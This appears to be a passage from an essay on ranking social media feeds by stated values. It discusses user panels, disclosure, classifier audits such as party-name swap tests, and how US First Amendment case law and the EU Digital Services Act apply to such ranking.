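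Values could also be chosen through public deliberation, in which a panel of ordinary users hears arguments and decides which values the feed should promote. Jia and colleagues suggest that participatory processes could help choose values and that researchers should involve marginalized communities. A panel would have more legitimacy than a product team, especially if its members were randomly selected from users.

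But the panel's decisions might be too general to be useful. Nearly all its members might vote for less hostility and then disagree over the post about the polling stations. The panel would therefore have to judge example posts as well as principles, and the platform would have to check that the classifier followed those judgments. A panel from one country would have little authority over users in another, and if the company sets the questions, it can influence the answers.

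### Disclosure and audits

Value-based ranking is easier to disclose than engagement ranking because users can read and dispute a definition written in plain language. They could object, for example, that it treats every challenge to an election result as undemocratic. X publishes its code, but users can't tell from a neural network why it predicts they will reply to a post. A useful disclosure would need to include the full prompt, the model version, the size of the penalty and the share of each side's posts that the classifier flags. Few users would read it, and it would also help people write posts that evade the classifier.

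Auditors could do the reading for them and run tests that outsiders can't. For example, they could swap the names of the parties in a large sample of posts and score both versions. If the classifier flags 40% of attacks on one party but 30% of the same attacks after the swap, it is treating the parties differently. Some swapped posts would make no sense, because real accusations involve particular people and events, so auditors would also have to compare the model's labels with human ones.

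An audit can show whether a platform applies its definition consistently, but not whether the definition is good. The post about the stolen election would pass the swap test because it would fall 150 places whichever party it accused, but it would fall just as far if the accusation were true.

Because the remedies offset some of each other's weaknesses, the most defensible system would combine a narrow, published definition with outside audits, a notice to users and an easy way to switch the ranking off. Someone would still have to choose the default, but users could find out who did and what they chose.

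### Ranking choices under US and EU law

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts but gave guidance on ranking. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Online speech showdown*, the Court treated platforms' decisions to sort, rank and remove posts as speech that the First Amendment protects from government interference.

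The digital rights group EFF explains that this covers curation under a platform's own content rules. The Court did not decide whether the same protection applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same question in a separate opinion, quoted in MediaPost's *Court Upholds California Restrictions On Social Media Recommendations*. She contrasted an algorithm that carries out a platform's editorial judgment with one that "just presents automatically" whatever a user will probably like.

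A platform that demotes hostile posts under its own published standards may have stronger First Amendment protection than one that only predicts clicks. A law requiring platforms to demote such posts could be challenged under the First Amendment. It is less clear how courts would treat a feed ranked by values that each user sets, since the platform writes the definitions but the user makes the choice. The First Amendment restrains the government, so it does not give authors a right to a higher place in a private company's feed.

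Courts are now working out these limits in a dispute over a California law that restricts personalized feeds for minors. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block that restriction. The court wrote that *Moody* had "left open the outer limits of which algorithm-based feeds are expressive", according to *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported California in the case.

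In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused a further request to suspend the restrictions, according to Daily Journal's *Is an algorithmic feed speech?*. He reasoned that the platforms' algorithms promoted users' speech, not the companies' own, as Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* explains. A commentary from the think tank AEI objects that this arguably relies on too narrow a reading of *Moody*. The ruling is preliminary and concerns feeds based on minors' past behaviour, so it doesn't decide how courts would treat value-based ranking. But if other courts adopt its reasoning, governments could find it easier to regulate engagement ranking than ranking by a platform's stated values.

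The European Union regulates how platforms run their recommendation systems more than which values they choose. Its Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to explain the main criteria that determine what they recommend. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. These large platforms have to assess and reduce risks to civic debate, elections and fundamental rights, and pay for an independent audit every year. A platform could present value-based reranking as a way to reduce risks to civic debate, but would also have to consider the risk to free expression.

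The Act also requires platforms to give authors a reason when they demote a post for being illegal or violating the platform's terms. A platform would therefore have to notify the Green supporter if its terms banned partisan hostility, but might not have to if it only ranked hostile posts lower as a matter of preference.
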